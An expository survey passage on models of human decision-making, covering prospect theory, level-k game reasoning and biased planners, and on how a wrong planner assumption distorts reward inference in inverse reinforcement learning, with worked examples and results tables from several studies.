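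The simplest planner for gambles uses expected utility with noise. It multiplies the utility of each outcome (its reward) by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses between gambles with the Boltzmann formula. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, distorts both the outcomes and the probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a different group from the Kwon and colleagues of the firefly task, use this value function for an outcome $x$:

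$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & x \geq 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha'} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Exponents below 1 make the difference between 100 and 110 feel smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much losses matter. With $\lambda = 2$ and equal exponents, losing 10 counts twice as much as winning 10. The weighting function replaces a probability $p$ with

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\kappa}}{\big(p^{\kappa} + (1-p)^{\kappa}\big)^{1/\kappa}}$$

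With $\kappa = 0.61$, a 5% chance gets a weight of 13%, a 50% chance 42% and a 95% chance 79%. Losses can have a different $\kappa$ from gains.

The theory is "cumulative" because the weight of a gain depends on its rank. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 10%, $15 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. The $100 gets a weight of $w(0.1)$ = 19%. The $15 gets $w(0.5) - w(0.1)$ = 23%, because the person has a 50% chance of winning at least $15 and a 10% chance of winning more.

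It is unclear which of these distortions belong to the planner. Treating a 5% chance as 13% looks like a mistake. But someone who gives losses double weight may really suffer that much from them, or may only expect to. A modeller who wants to act on the person's behalf has to decide between these readings, and can't do so from the person's choices alone.

### One gamble, two utilities

Suppose a person picks a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $15 exactly half the time. For any $\beta$ above zero, the two options then have equal value to them. Let the utility of $15 be 15 and the utility of nothing be 0. A modeller who assumes expected utility solves $0.1\,u = 15$ and infers that $100 has a utility of 150. Under prospect theory with $\kappa = 0.61$, the 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, so the modeller solves $0.186\,u = 15$ and infers a utility of about 81.

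| Assumed planner | Inferred utility of $100 | Exponent $\alpha$ this implies | Predicted share choosing the $100 gamble when both chances are halved ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with noise | 150 | 1.21 | 50% |
| Prospect theory | 81 | 0.89 | 99% |

So the two modellers disagree about whether an extra dollar matters more or less to this person as the sum grows. The last column shows a choice that distinguishes the two models, between a 5% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $15. Expected utility still predicts an even split, because halving both probabilities halves both values. Prospect theory predicts that nearly everyone would choose the 5% chance of $100, because halving the probabilities reduces its weight less than that of the other option.

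### Ten thousand choice problems

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices on 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. This was more than 30 times as many problems as in any earlier dataset. They fitted each model to about 9,000 problems, tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

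The researchers used neural networks to learn functions from the data instead of assuming formulas like the ones above. For expected utility, a network learned the utility function that best predicted choices, while the rest of the theory stayed fixed. For prospect theory, they learned a probability weighting function as well. Their most flexible model was a network that took both gambles as input and predicted the choice directly, without a theory. The table shows how often each model predicted the majority choice on problems not used in training.

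| Model | Majority choice predicted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility function | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Prospect theory, learned utility and weighting | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% | 15.2% |

Adding probability weighting to expected utility correctly predicts about 9 more problems in 1,000. This gain is very small, yet in the example above the same assumption changed the inferred utility from valuing large sums more than proportionally to valuing them less than proportionally. The learned weighting function overweighted low and medium probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. A modeller who took $\kappa$ from the classic studies might therefore overcorrect.

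The largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the contents of the other. In such a model, $100 has no single utility to infer, as in the heuristic models of delayed payments. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the effect came from the outcomes rather than the probabilities.

Their mixture of theories puts this in a more readable form. It contains two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse, and two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights small ones. Networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each function to use. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model instead predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. The mixture did nearly as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. It also predicted individual people's held-out choices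 better than prospect theory did, with a mean squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

If the mixture is roughly right, loss aversion depends on the gamble, so a modeller can't measure it on one set of gambles and then apply it to another. The best predictors of which utility function people used were the largest outcome, the smallest outcome and how much the outcomes varied.

### When data are scarce

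The unrestricted network predicts best only because it has thousands of problems to learn from. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition in which twenty teams submitted models, with only 210 problems for training and 60 for testing. The only model that used no behavioural theory came 16th. A purely behavioural model came second, and its predictions weren't significantly worse than the winner's.

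The winner was a machine-learning model whose inputs included the predictions of a behavioural model called BEAST. For each gamble, BEAST combines the expected value with the results of several kinds of imagined draws, so it predicts that people tend to avoid options they would often regret. A modeller using BEAST would explain an aversion to a gamble by those draws, while one using expected utility would explain it by a curved utility function.

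After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues compared theories on the problems with known probabilities and no feedback, fitting them on 182 problems and testing them on 48. The error is the average squared gap between the predicted and observed share of people choosing an option, so an error of 0.01 means a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

| Model | Error on its own | Error as an input to a random forest |
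|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |

The gap between prospect theory with and without noise is more than ten times the gap between noisy prospect theory and BEAST. A model without noise has to predict that everybody chooses the same option, which produces a large error when they don't. BEAST's lead is harder to interpret than it looks, because BEAST was also fitted to choices made after feedback and to problems with unknown probabilities. The comparison doesn't include expected utility.

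With about 9,000 training problems, BEAST lost to Peterson and colleagues' network. Their 21 other published theories did no better than prospect theory.

### Yellow lights and unstable towers

In these datasets, the modeller takes the payoffs directly from the screen. Kwon and colleagues wanted robots to predict what people do in more natural situations, and compared prospect theory with a "noisily rational" model, which applies the Boltzmann formula to expected reward.

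In one study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red 95% of the time in one condition and 5% in the other. Most people stopped in both, although accelerating was the better choice when the chance of red was 5%. When one option was far better, people chose it in 93% of trials, so they seemed to be trying to do well.

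A noisily rational model can't explain why most people chose the worse option, because even at its noisiest it predicts an even split. Prospect theory can explain why they stopped if drivers overweight the risk of a ticket. If they weigh a 5% chance as 13%, they fear a $500 ticket as much as they would fear one of about $1,300 if they weighed the chance correctly. A modeller who assumed they did weigh it correctly would infer a ticket of about $1,300.

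In the second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online study preferred the stable tower. Prospect theory again fitted the choices much better.

These two comparisons are weak evidence for it. The researchers scored both models on the same choices they had used for fitting, and prospect theory had six adjustable parameters, often to match a single percentage. The significance tests also seem to count samples of the fitted parameters instead of people, since the online study had 50 participants but its test has 29 degrees of freedom. Finally, the baseline had no utility curve. With undistorted probabilities, any utility exponent below 0.97 makes the stable tower the better choice, so a slight curve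 would have been enough to explain that choice.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is more convincing. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they had a 95% chance of being in one grid and a 5% chance of being in another with different rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted each person's parameters on one maze and predicted that person's path through the other. Prospect theory had the higher held-out likelihood (p < 0.05).

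One possible reason is that probability weighting can reconcile two choices that otherwise require different exponents. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 over a certain 2. With undistorted probabilities, that choice requires an exponent above 1.19, while refusing the unstable tower requires one below 0.97. With $\kappa = 0.5$, any exponent from 0.74 to 0.84 produces both choices. This evidence is suggestive at best, because different people made the two choices in different tasks.

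Kwon and colleagues also had the robot use each model to predict people's choices. Ten people each built a tower with both versions of the robot. They finished faster with the one that used prospect theory, because it less often reached for the cup they wanted. A robot that always predicted the stable tower would presumably have done as well. The robot had to be given the rewards and probabilities in advance, so the study doesn't test whether prospect theory recovers an unknown reward.

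### Guessing what the other player will do

When the outcome depends on somebody else, a player needs beliefs about that person's planner. In the colour-naming game, for example, speakers and listeners reasoned about each other. In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. This one comes from *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

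| | Column player picks C | Column player picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Row player picks B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best response to what the other actually does. Here the row player picks B in every equilibrium. C is never worse than D for the column player, and B is the best response to C.

The behavioural models relax this in different ways:

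- Quantal response is the Boltzmann formula applied to expected payoffs, given some belief about the other player. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's belief matches the other's actual noisy behaviour.
- In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random or by some simple rule. A level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Quantal level-k adds Boltzmann noise at every level above 0.
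- In a quantal cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player responds noisily to a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportion to how common the player thinks they are.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ per point and a level-0 player chooses by tossing a coin. A level-1 row player expects C half the time, so A is worth 23.5 points and B 24.5, and the player is only slightly more likely to pick B. A level-1 column player values C at 11 and D at 4.5, so picks C 66% of the time. A level-2 row player anticipates this, which raises B's advantage over A from 1 point to 6.

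| Row player's planner | Believed chance of C | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | at least 47% | 100% |
| Quantal level 1 | 50% | 52% |
| Quantal level 2 | 66% | 65% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, level 2 (levels 0 and 1 equally common) | 58% | 59% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 62% | 62% |

A player's level depends on what level-0 players are assumed to do. If level-0 column players always went for the biggest number they could see, they would pick C, and a level-1 row player would have a strong reason to pick B. The same behaviour would then count as one fewer step of reasoning.

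### Held-out predictions for 2,416 games

The largest earlier meta-analysis of such models, Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), covered about 140 games. Zhu and colleagues generated 2,416 games and had 4,673 people play 20 each, against a new opponent every time and without learning the results. This produced 93,460 choices, or about 39 per game.

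Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) fitted the models on a random 90% of the games and tested them on the rest, and did this ten times. They also ran a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. The errors below come from a preprint of the study and are again squared differences between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing an option.

| Model | Held-out games | New games and new people |
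|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 0.1680 |
| Even split | 0.0875 | – |
| Level 1, noise, risk aversion | 0.0218 | 0.0203 |
| Level 2, plus beliefs about the other's noise | 0.0182 | 0.0160 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, with the same additions | 0.0183 | 0.0166 |
| Level 1, with noise that depends on the game | 0.0145 | 0.0128 |
| Mixture of levels, with noise and beliefs that depend on the game | 0.0096 | 0.0081 |
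| Neural network | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |

Nash equilibrium had almost twice the error of predicting an even split in every game. Zhu and colleagues' headline measure is the share of the neural network's improvement over guessing that each model achieves. They give Nash equilibrium 22%, a more favourable result than its error, but that figure uses only how well its predictions correlate with behaviour. Level 1 with noise and risk aversion reaches 82%, and the best mixture reaches 97%.

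A better theory would have little left to explain, because with 39 choices per game, sampling error alone would contribute about 0.004 to the score, more than half of the network's error. The results also hold up well on new people, which few of the planner studies have tested.

The data don't show how deeply people reason. Level 2 and the quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels, had nearly identical errors once players could hold separate beliefs about how noisy their opponents were. In the fitted level-2 model, the average player's own $\beta$ was 9.3, but the $\beta$ they attributed to the opponent was only 1.1. A player who thinks the opponent is that noisy comes close to believing that the opponent chooses at random, as a level-1 player does. In the example game, a level-2 row player with the same ratio between the two $\beta$ values would pick B 54% of the time, much nearer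 to level 1's 52% than to the original 65%.

Letting the noise vary from game to game greatly improved the predictions. The modelled noise was higher, for instance, in games that need more steps of reasoning. On the new games, an index of complexity built from such features correlated with how long people took to choose (0.23) and how unsure they said they were (0.24). These correlations are modest but give independent evidence that some games are harder.

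### Where the error goes when the payoffs are known

The experimenters set the payoffs in these games, so the modeller already knows how many points each outcome is worth. If the modeller assumes the wrong planner, the error must show up in something other than those values.

Suppose a level-2 row player picks B 65% of the time, but the modeller assumes the player is level 1. If the player expected the opponent to choose by coin toss, B would be better by only one point, which is too little to explain the 65% at $\beta = 0.1$. The modeller can fit the choices by raising $\beta$ to 0.6, or by keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 and giving the utility function an exponent of about 1.37, which makes the player seem to love risk. If the 34 had been an unknown reward, the modeller would have inferred 44.

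The inflated $\beta$ gives wrong predictions in a game where one option is better by 10 points whatever the other player does. Beliefs about the other player don't affect the choice in this game. The true player picks the better option 73% of the time, but the modeller with $\beta = 0.6$ predicts nearly 100%.

Something like this may be happening in the real data. Adding risk aversion to the level-1 model with noise lowered its held-out error from 0.0255 to 0.0218. But the most anyone could win in a game was 50 cents, and people are unlikely to be seriously averse to risk over such sums. The curved utility more likely stands in for something else, such as a habit of looking at the worst payoff first or a weaker grasp of differences between large numbers.

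Some of the apparent noise may also be a preference for fairness. Among the features that Zhu and colleagues used to explain the noise, inequality, meaning how far the player's highest possible payoff exceeds the opponent's, had the largest coefficient. People looked noisier when they stood to win more than the other person. These models assume that players care only about their own payoff, so if some people gave up points to be fair, the models could represent that only as noise.

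Letting noise depend on the game also makes the utility function harder to identify. A $\beta$ fitted separately to each game can match any choice share as long as most people choose the option with higher utility, so only games in which most people choose the apparently worse option would provide evidence about the function's curvature. Zhu and colleagues' network is more constrained, because it has to predict the noise in games it hasn't seen.

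### Reasoning levels on a merging lane

Drivers' payoffs aren't known in advance, so the modeller has to infer both the reward and the level of reasoning. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) did this in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* for pairs of drivers, one of whom had to merge into the other's lane. They used quantal level-k, which earlier work had found to be the best predictor of strategic behaviour. Their level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object and maximises immediate reward.

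The reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort (gentle acceleration) and safety (distance from the other car). For any candidate weights, the method computes the policy of a driver at each level. It then works through the recording half a second at a time, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each level:

$$P(k \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \propto \pi^{k}(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

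If a level-2 driver would accelerate with probability 0.6 and a level-1 driver with probability 0.2, two accelerations in a row make level 2 nine times as likely as level 1, starting from even odds. The method then adjusts the weights to make the recorded driving more probable, averaging over the levels, and repeats.

For simulated drivers who followed this model exactly, the inferred weights correlated strongly with the true ones. Tian and colleagues treat their comparison with other methods on these simulated data as a sanity check. For human drivers, they fitted the model to 30 recorded merges and used it to regenerate 15 others. They compared it with two other methods. One assumed that every driver reasons at level 1. The other assigned one driver to lead and one to follow, and let each respond to the other's real trajectory.

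| Model | Average distance from the real trajectories | Yield decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

If each merge counts as one decision, these percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 out of 15, so the lead over the level-1 model could be chance. The difference in trajectories is more persuasive. In Tian and colleagues' example, the level-1 model had both drivers hesitate, each expecting the other to keep going regardless, until the merging car ran out of lane. Their paper gives likelihoods only for the training merges and has no comparison with a plain Boltzmann planner that predicts the other car's motion without reasoning about its driver.

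The inferred rewards changed a good deal:

| Model | Merging driver values | Driver already in the lane values |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | progress, comfort and safety in balance | mostly progress and comfort |
| Everyone at level 1 | mostly safety and comfort | mostly safety and comfort |
| Leader and follower | mostly safety and comfort | safety or progress, depending on the starting point of the fit |

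Tian and colleagues find the low weight on safety in the first row plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to the other driver. That explanation fits the planner better than the reward, since a driver who expects the merging car to give way can care a lot about safety and still keep going. The reasoning levels are meant to separate that expectation from the preference, so if the low weight reflects the expectation, the model hasn't fully separated them. The method also fixes each driver's level for the whole merge, although they noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the upper hand in the first moments.

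## Checking the inferred reward where the true reward is known

Tian and colleagues could measure how closely their model reproduced the merging drivers' trajectories, but nobody knows how much those drivers cared about safety. To check an inferred reward, a researcher has to know what the person wanted, either because the person is simulated or because the researcher set the goal and paid the person for reaching it. Accurate predictions aren't enough, because a wrong planner combined with a wrong reward can still reproduce every action.

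### Three explanations of one turn

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour, as long as the planner is unrestricted. Suppose a driver always turns left at junction A. All three of these pairs explain it perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | 1 for turning left, 0 for going straight on |
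| Picks the worst action | −1 for turning left, 0 for going straight on |
| Turns left whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Watching the driver on more trips doesn't show whether the driver's reward is $R$ or $-R$, because a planner that picks the worst action under $-R$ behaves exactly like one that picks the best action under $R$, on every map and for every destination. The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry. In its trajectory form, changing the sign of both $\beta$ and the reward leaves $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$ the same, so a modeller who allows only positive $\beta$ has already assumed that people favour trajectories with higher reward.

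This ambiguity could cause an assistant that acts on the inferred reward to do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer. If every reward is compatible with the driver's behaviour, observing the driver can't rule out that reward.

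Preferring the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to choose among the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the driver's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three pairs, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be, even though at least two of them are wrong.

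Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these three. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems smaller for wine. The problem with simplicity remains even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the correct explanation adds almost nothing to its length, but the resulting reward is the opposite of what the person wants.

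### Assumptions and data that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that modellers need "normative assumptions" about what people value or how well they plan, which observation can't supply. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* considers three: that people plan the same way across similar tasks, that they plan nearly optimally, and that the modeller knows what they wanted in some of the tasks. The first isn't enough by itself, because someone could consistently pick the worst action.

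Known rewards are more useful because they can rule out some planners. If an experimenter pays a driver to reach the station quickly and the driver takes the quicker turn, the driver isn't picking the worst action. Paying the driver to reach several different places also rules out a planner that ignores the reward. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to infer beliefs, and Ghosal and colleagues used them to fit $\beta$. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning a direct mapping from behaviour to reward, without a planner, using behaviour with known or labelled rewards.

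Asking people what they want is a less reliable check. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that biases could affect these reports too, so an experimenter with the wrong theory of those biases would still be wrong about the person's preferences. Their study therefore used simulated people, whose true reward is known.

### Measuring the error in a reward

Even when the true reward is known, researchers can measure the error in an inferred reward in several ways that give different results. Suppose a person values a café at 3, a noodle shop at 2 and a donut shop at 0, and three models infer the rewards in this table. The loss is the value the person misses if an assistant picks the place with the highest inferred reward.

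| Inferred rewards (café, noodles, donuts) | Squared distance from the truth | Correlation with the truth | Loss, all open | Loss, café closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 | 13 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4, 2.5, 0 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 2 | 8 | 0.14 | 0 | 2 |

Doubling every reward produces the largest squared distance but never leads to a bad choice. The rewards with the smallest distance lead the person to choose the noodle shop instead of the café. Correlation, which Kim and colleagues used to compare rewards in the pedestrian and highway tasks, ignores changes of scale but doesn't show which choices will be wrong.

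In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) compare rewards by how they rank policies. Two rewards may share only the best policy, or they may rank all policies in the same order. The inferred rewards of 3, 0 and 2 put the right place first but the others in the wrong order, so they fail when the café closes.

They prove that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. One is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Another is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The third is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi$ to each state and adds

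$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 at junction B and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The reward of the side street rises from −2 to 8, and the rewards of the two streets out of B fall from −2 and −3 to −12 and −13. Every route to the station still has the same total. A comparison of individual streets would report large errors, although the two rewards never disagree about a route.

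In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance, which removes these harmless differences before comparing two rewards. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that shaping and moving reward between outcomes can produce, scales both to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for a reward and its negative. If a person chooses repeatedly in a single state, shaping can only add a constant to every reward, and the distance becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards. The three rows of the table have distances of 0, 0.18 and 0.65.

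The loss from acting on an inferred reward is the most practical measure, but it depends on the environment the assistant acts in, as closing the café shows. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that some environments magnify even a small disagreement between two rewards. A modeller can't put a limit on the loss without knowing the environment in advance, so Hong and colleagues measure the squared distance between rewards instead.

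### Simulated people with eight biases

Chan and colleagues created biased planners by changing the calculation of each state's value, one part at a time. The eight changes produced Boltzmann noise, misjudged control over chance events, optimism or pessimism, loss aversion, attention to the best moment of an experience, steep discounting, a truncated horizon and hyperbolic discounting. They ran each planner in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. An observer then used Bayes' rule to infer the reward from 64 possibilities. The score was the average negative log probability that the observer gave to the true reward, so an observer who learnt nothing would score $\ln 64 = 4.16$.

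When the observer knew the bias exactly, irrational behaviour was often more informative than perfect planning. This was true of every bias except loss aversion, for at least one strength of the bias. With 30 observed steps, optimism was the most informative.

This is because a perfect planner can behave identically under many rewards. In one grid, the perfect planner always walks around a hole to reach a large reward, no matter how much a smaller reward nearby is worth. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so its path shows whether that reward has any value.

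They found the same pattern with simulated drivers who had to merge between two cars. The observer chose among four rewards in one test, and a different algorithm estimated the reward directly in another. Cosine similarity, which is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages, measures how accurate that estimate is. The return is the normalised reward from acting on the estimate.

| Driver's planning horizon | Loss for the true reward | Cosine similarity | Return |
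|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four rewards, a uniform guess has a loss of $\ln 4 = 1.386$, so the observer learnt almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. This driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The measures give different rankings here too. The reward inferred from the three-step driver was closest to the truth, but the one inferred from the five-step driver earned more.

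These results don't mean that human biases make rewards easier to infer. Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most informative strength, and extreme strengths often made the reward harder to infer. The benefit also requires the observer to know the planner. When the observer instead assumed Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$, its inferences were worse than the prior alone.

For example, a short-sighted walker may take a small reward because the larger one lies beyond the walker's horizon. An observer who assumes the walker considered both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Assuming the wrong planner caused errors much larger than the differences between the biases, but assuming an approximately correct planner often avoided most of that error. In many cases, assuming the right bias with the wrong strength worked better than assuming noise,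 and so did mistaking a truncated horizon for steep discounting or the reverse.

The noise model was at a disadvantage because its $\beta$ was fixed at a high value. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting $\beta$ prevented most of the regret for one combination of biases. The log score also penalises confident errors heavily, so a robot acting on the inferred reward might lose less reward than the score suggests. Simulations therefore provide good evidence that a confident noise model can be worse than no inference, but it isn't clear how much worse it would be, if at all, with a fitted $\beta$.

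### Learning the planner from simulated demonstrators

If the modeller doesn't know which bias a person has, the planner could be learnt from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this with a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning. The demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Six chose without noise: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead. Another six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise.

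The researchers gave the network 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, it learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and inferred the rewards of the other 1,000. In another, it had none of the rewards, started by imitating a perfect planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows the reward earned by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often the fitted planner and reward predicted the perfect planner's moves after the walls changed position.

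| How the modeller obtained the planner | Reward earned, noise-free demonstrators | Reward earned, noisy demonstrators | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 62.0% |
| Learned with rewards unknown, starting near-perfect | 87% | 86% | 63.6% |
| Learned with rewards unknown, no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 72.4% |
| Network assumed a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 61.3% |
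| Network assumed a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% | 59.8% |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 25.7% |

Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, both methods that learned the demonstrator's planner did better than both that assumed a fixed one. But the researchers concluded that the loss from the network's imprecision was larger than the gain from learning the bias. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, the exact calculation led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for a planner learned from known rewards.

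That conclusion holds only for the noise-free demonstrators. When the demonstrator planned perfectly except for Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation earned 8.7% and the learned planner 91.4%. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact calculation averaged 72% and the planner learned from known rewards 89.5%. So it was usually safer to use an imprecise planner adapted to the demonstrator than a precise one built on the wrong assumption about noise.

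For the perfect planner, the version that predicted moves best inferred a worthless reward, while the best reward came from the version with the worst predictions. This happened even on a demanding held-out test that changed the layout of the grids. A network that starts with no assumption can use the reward map as an arbitrary code for predicting moves. Its earnings were 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the code revealed almost nothing about what any of them wanted.

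The prediction scores could also improve without the inferred reward improving. Several moves are often equally good, and a network might learn which of them a demonstrator tends to pick. The earnings are a fairly lenient measure too. The researchers suggest that finding the best square is enough to earn nearly the maximum, so a high percentage doesn't mean that the rest of the map is correct.

### People who teach by demonstration

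*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) found a similar gap between prediction and inference in human data. It used an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2016) in which 60 people walked across coloured grids to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gave eight possible rewards. Participants earned two cents per point.

One group earned points only for their own walk. The other group learned that someone would watch their walk, use it to work out which tiles were safe and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People in this group often walked over several safe colours or looped back over the same tiles, apparently to show that these were safe.

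Milli and Dragan compared two models. The literal model is a Boltzmann planner that cares only about the points from the walk. The teaching model is a Boltzmann planner with an extra reward for making the goal clear:

$$\text{reward for a step} = \text{points earned} + \kappa\,\big(B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $B_{\text{before}}$ and $B_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that an observer using the literal model assigns to the true reward before and after seeing the step, and $\kappa$ is how much the person cares about teaching. The teaching model is more realistic for people who know that somebody is learning from them.

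Their example of a walker who can cross the grass or keep to the pavement shows why the choice of model matters. If grass is allowed, a literal walker crosses it half the time, while a teacher always crosses it to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the observer starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to one third under the literal model and to zero under the teaching model. An observer who wrongly assumes the walker is teaching therefore becomes certain, after a single walk, that grass is forbidden.

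Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the observer share the same payoff. Treating a literal person as a teacher never does better than treating a teacher as literal, because a teacher helps a literal observer at least as much as a literal person does, and a literal person gets the best results from a literal observer. The theory also implies that an observer using the teaching model should do best with real teachers.

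The human data showed the same asymmetry but a different result for the teachers. The teaching model predicted the teachers' actions better than the literal model. But an observer using the literal model identified the teachers' true reward slightly more often (the difference wasn't significant). The worst results came from applying the teaching model to people who weren't trying to teach.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the teachers had behaved literally. When they fitted both models to each teacher, the literal model was the better fit for 30%. In simulations with this mixture of teachers, the teaching observer's accuracy fell to 90%. That was still better than the literal observer's, so the mixture can't fully explain the human result. The teachers must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

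A combined model, in which each action follows the teaching model with some probability and the literal model otherwise, predicted the teachers far better than either model alone, but it didn't improve the inferred rewards. Even a 1% share of the other model greatly improved the likelihood. This suggests that most of the gain came from no longer giving very low probabilities to actions people took, as in the pedestrian task. That change may not do much to distinguish one reward from another.

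The study gives good evidence that a more realistic model doesn't necessarily infer rewards better, but only weak evidence that the literal model is the better choice for teachers. Earlier work had fitted the models' parameters to the same kind of demonstrations, so the teaching model's advantage in prediction isn't a clean held-out result.

### How better prediction can lead to worse inference

Milli and Dragan also construct an example in which the model that better predicts behaviour is less accurate at inferring the reward. In a version with invented labels, nine people each want either A or B, and each person either goes to the one they want or waits.

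| | Want A, go to A | Want A, wait | Want B, wait | Want B, go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability under the accurate model | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability under the distorted model | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the observed frequencies exactly and has a negative log-likelihood of 0.64, compared with 0.79 for the distorted model. Under both models, anyone who goes to A or B reveals what they want, so only the three people who wait are hard to interpret. If the modeller initially assumes that people are equally likely to want A or B, the accurate model gives each waiting person an equal probability of wanting either. The distorted model gives each a two-thirds probability of wanting B, and two of the three do want B. It therefore assigns a higher joint probability to what all nine people want, 0.148 compared with 0.125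 for the accurate model.

The distorted model scores better only because its error cancels the modeller's mistake of starting from even odds, when six of the nine people want B. With the correct starting odds, the accurate model scores 0.148 and the distorted one 0.128. A good planner model can therefore appear to make inference worse when another assumption is wrong. This is a problem in practice because the modeller is trying to find out what people want, and so usually doesn't know the correct starting odds.

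### Small errors in the human model

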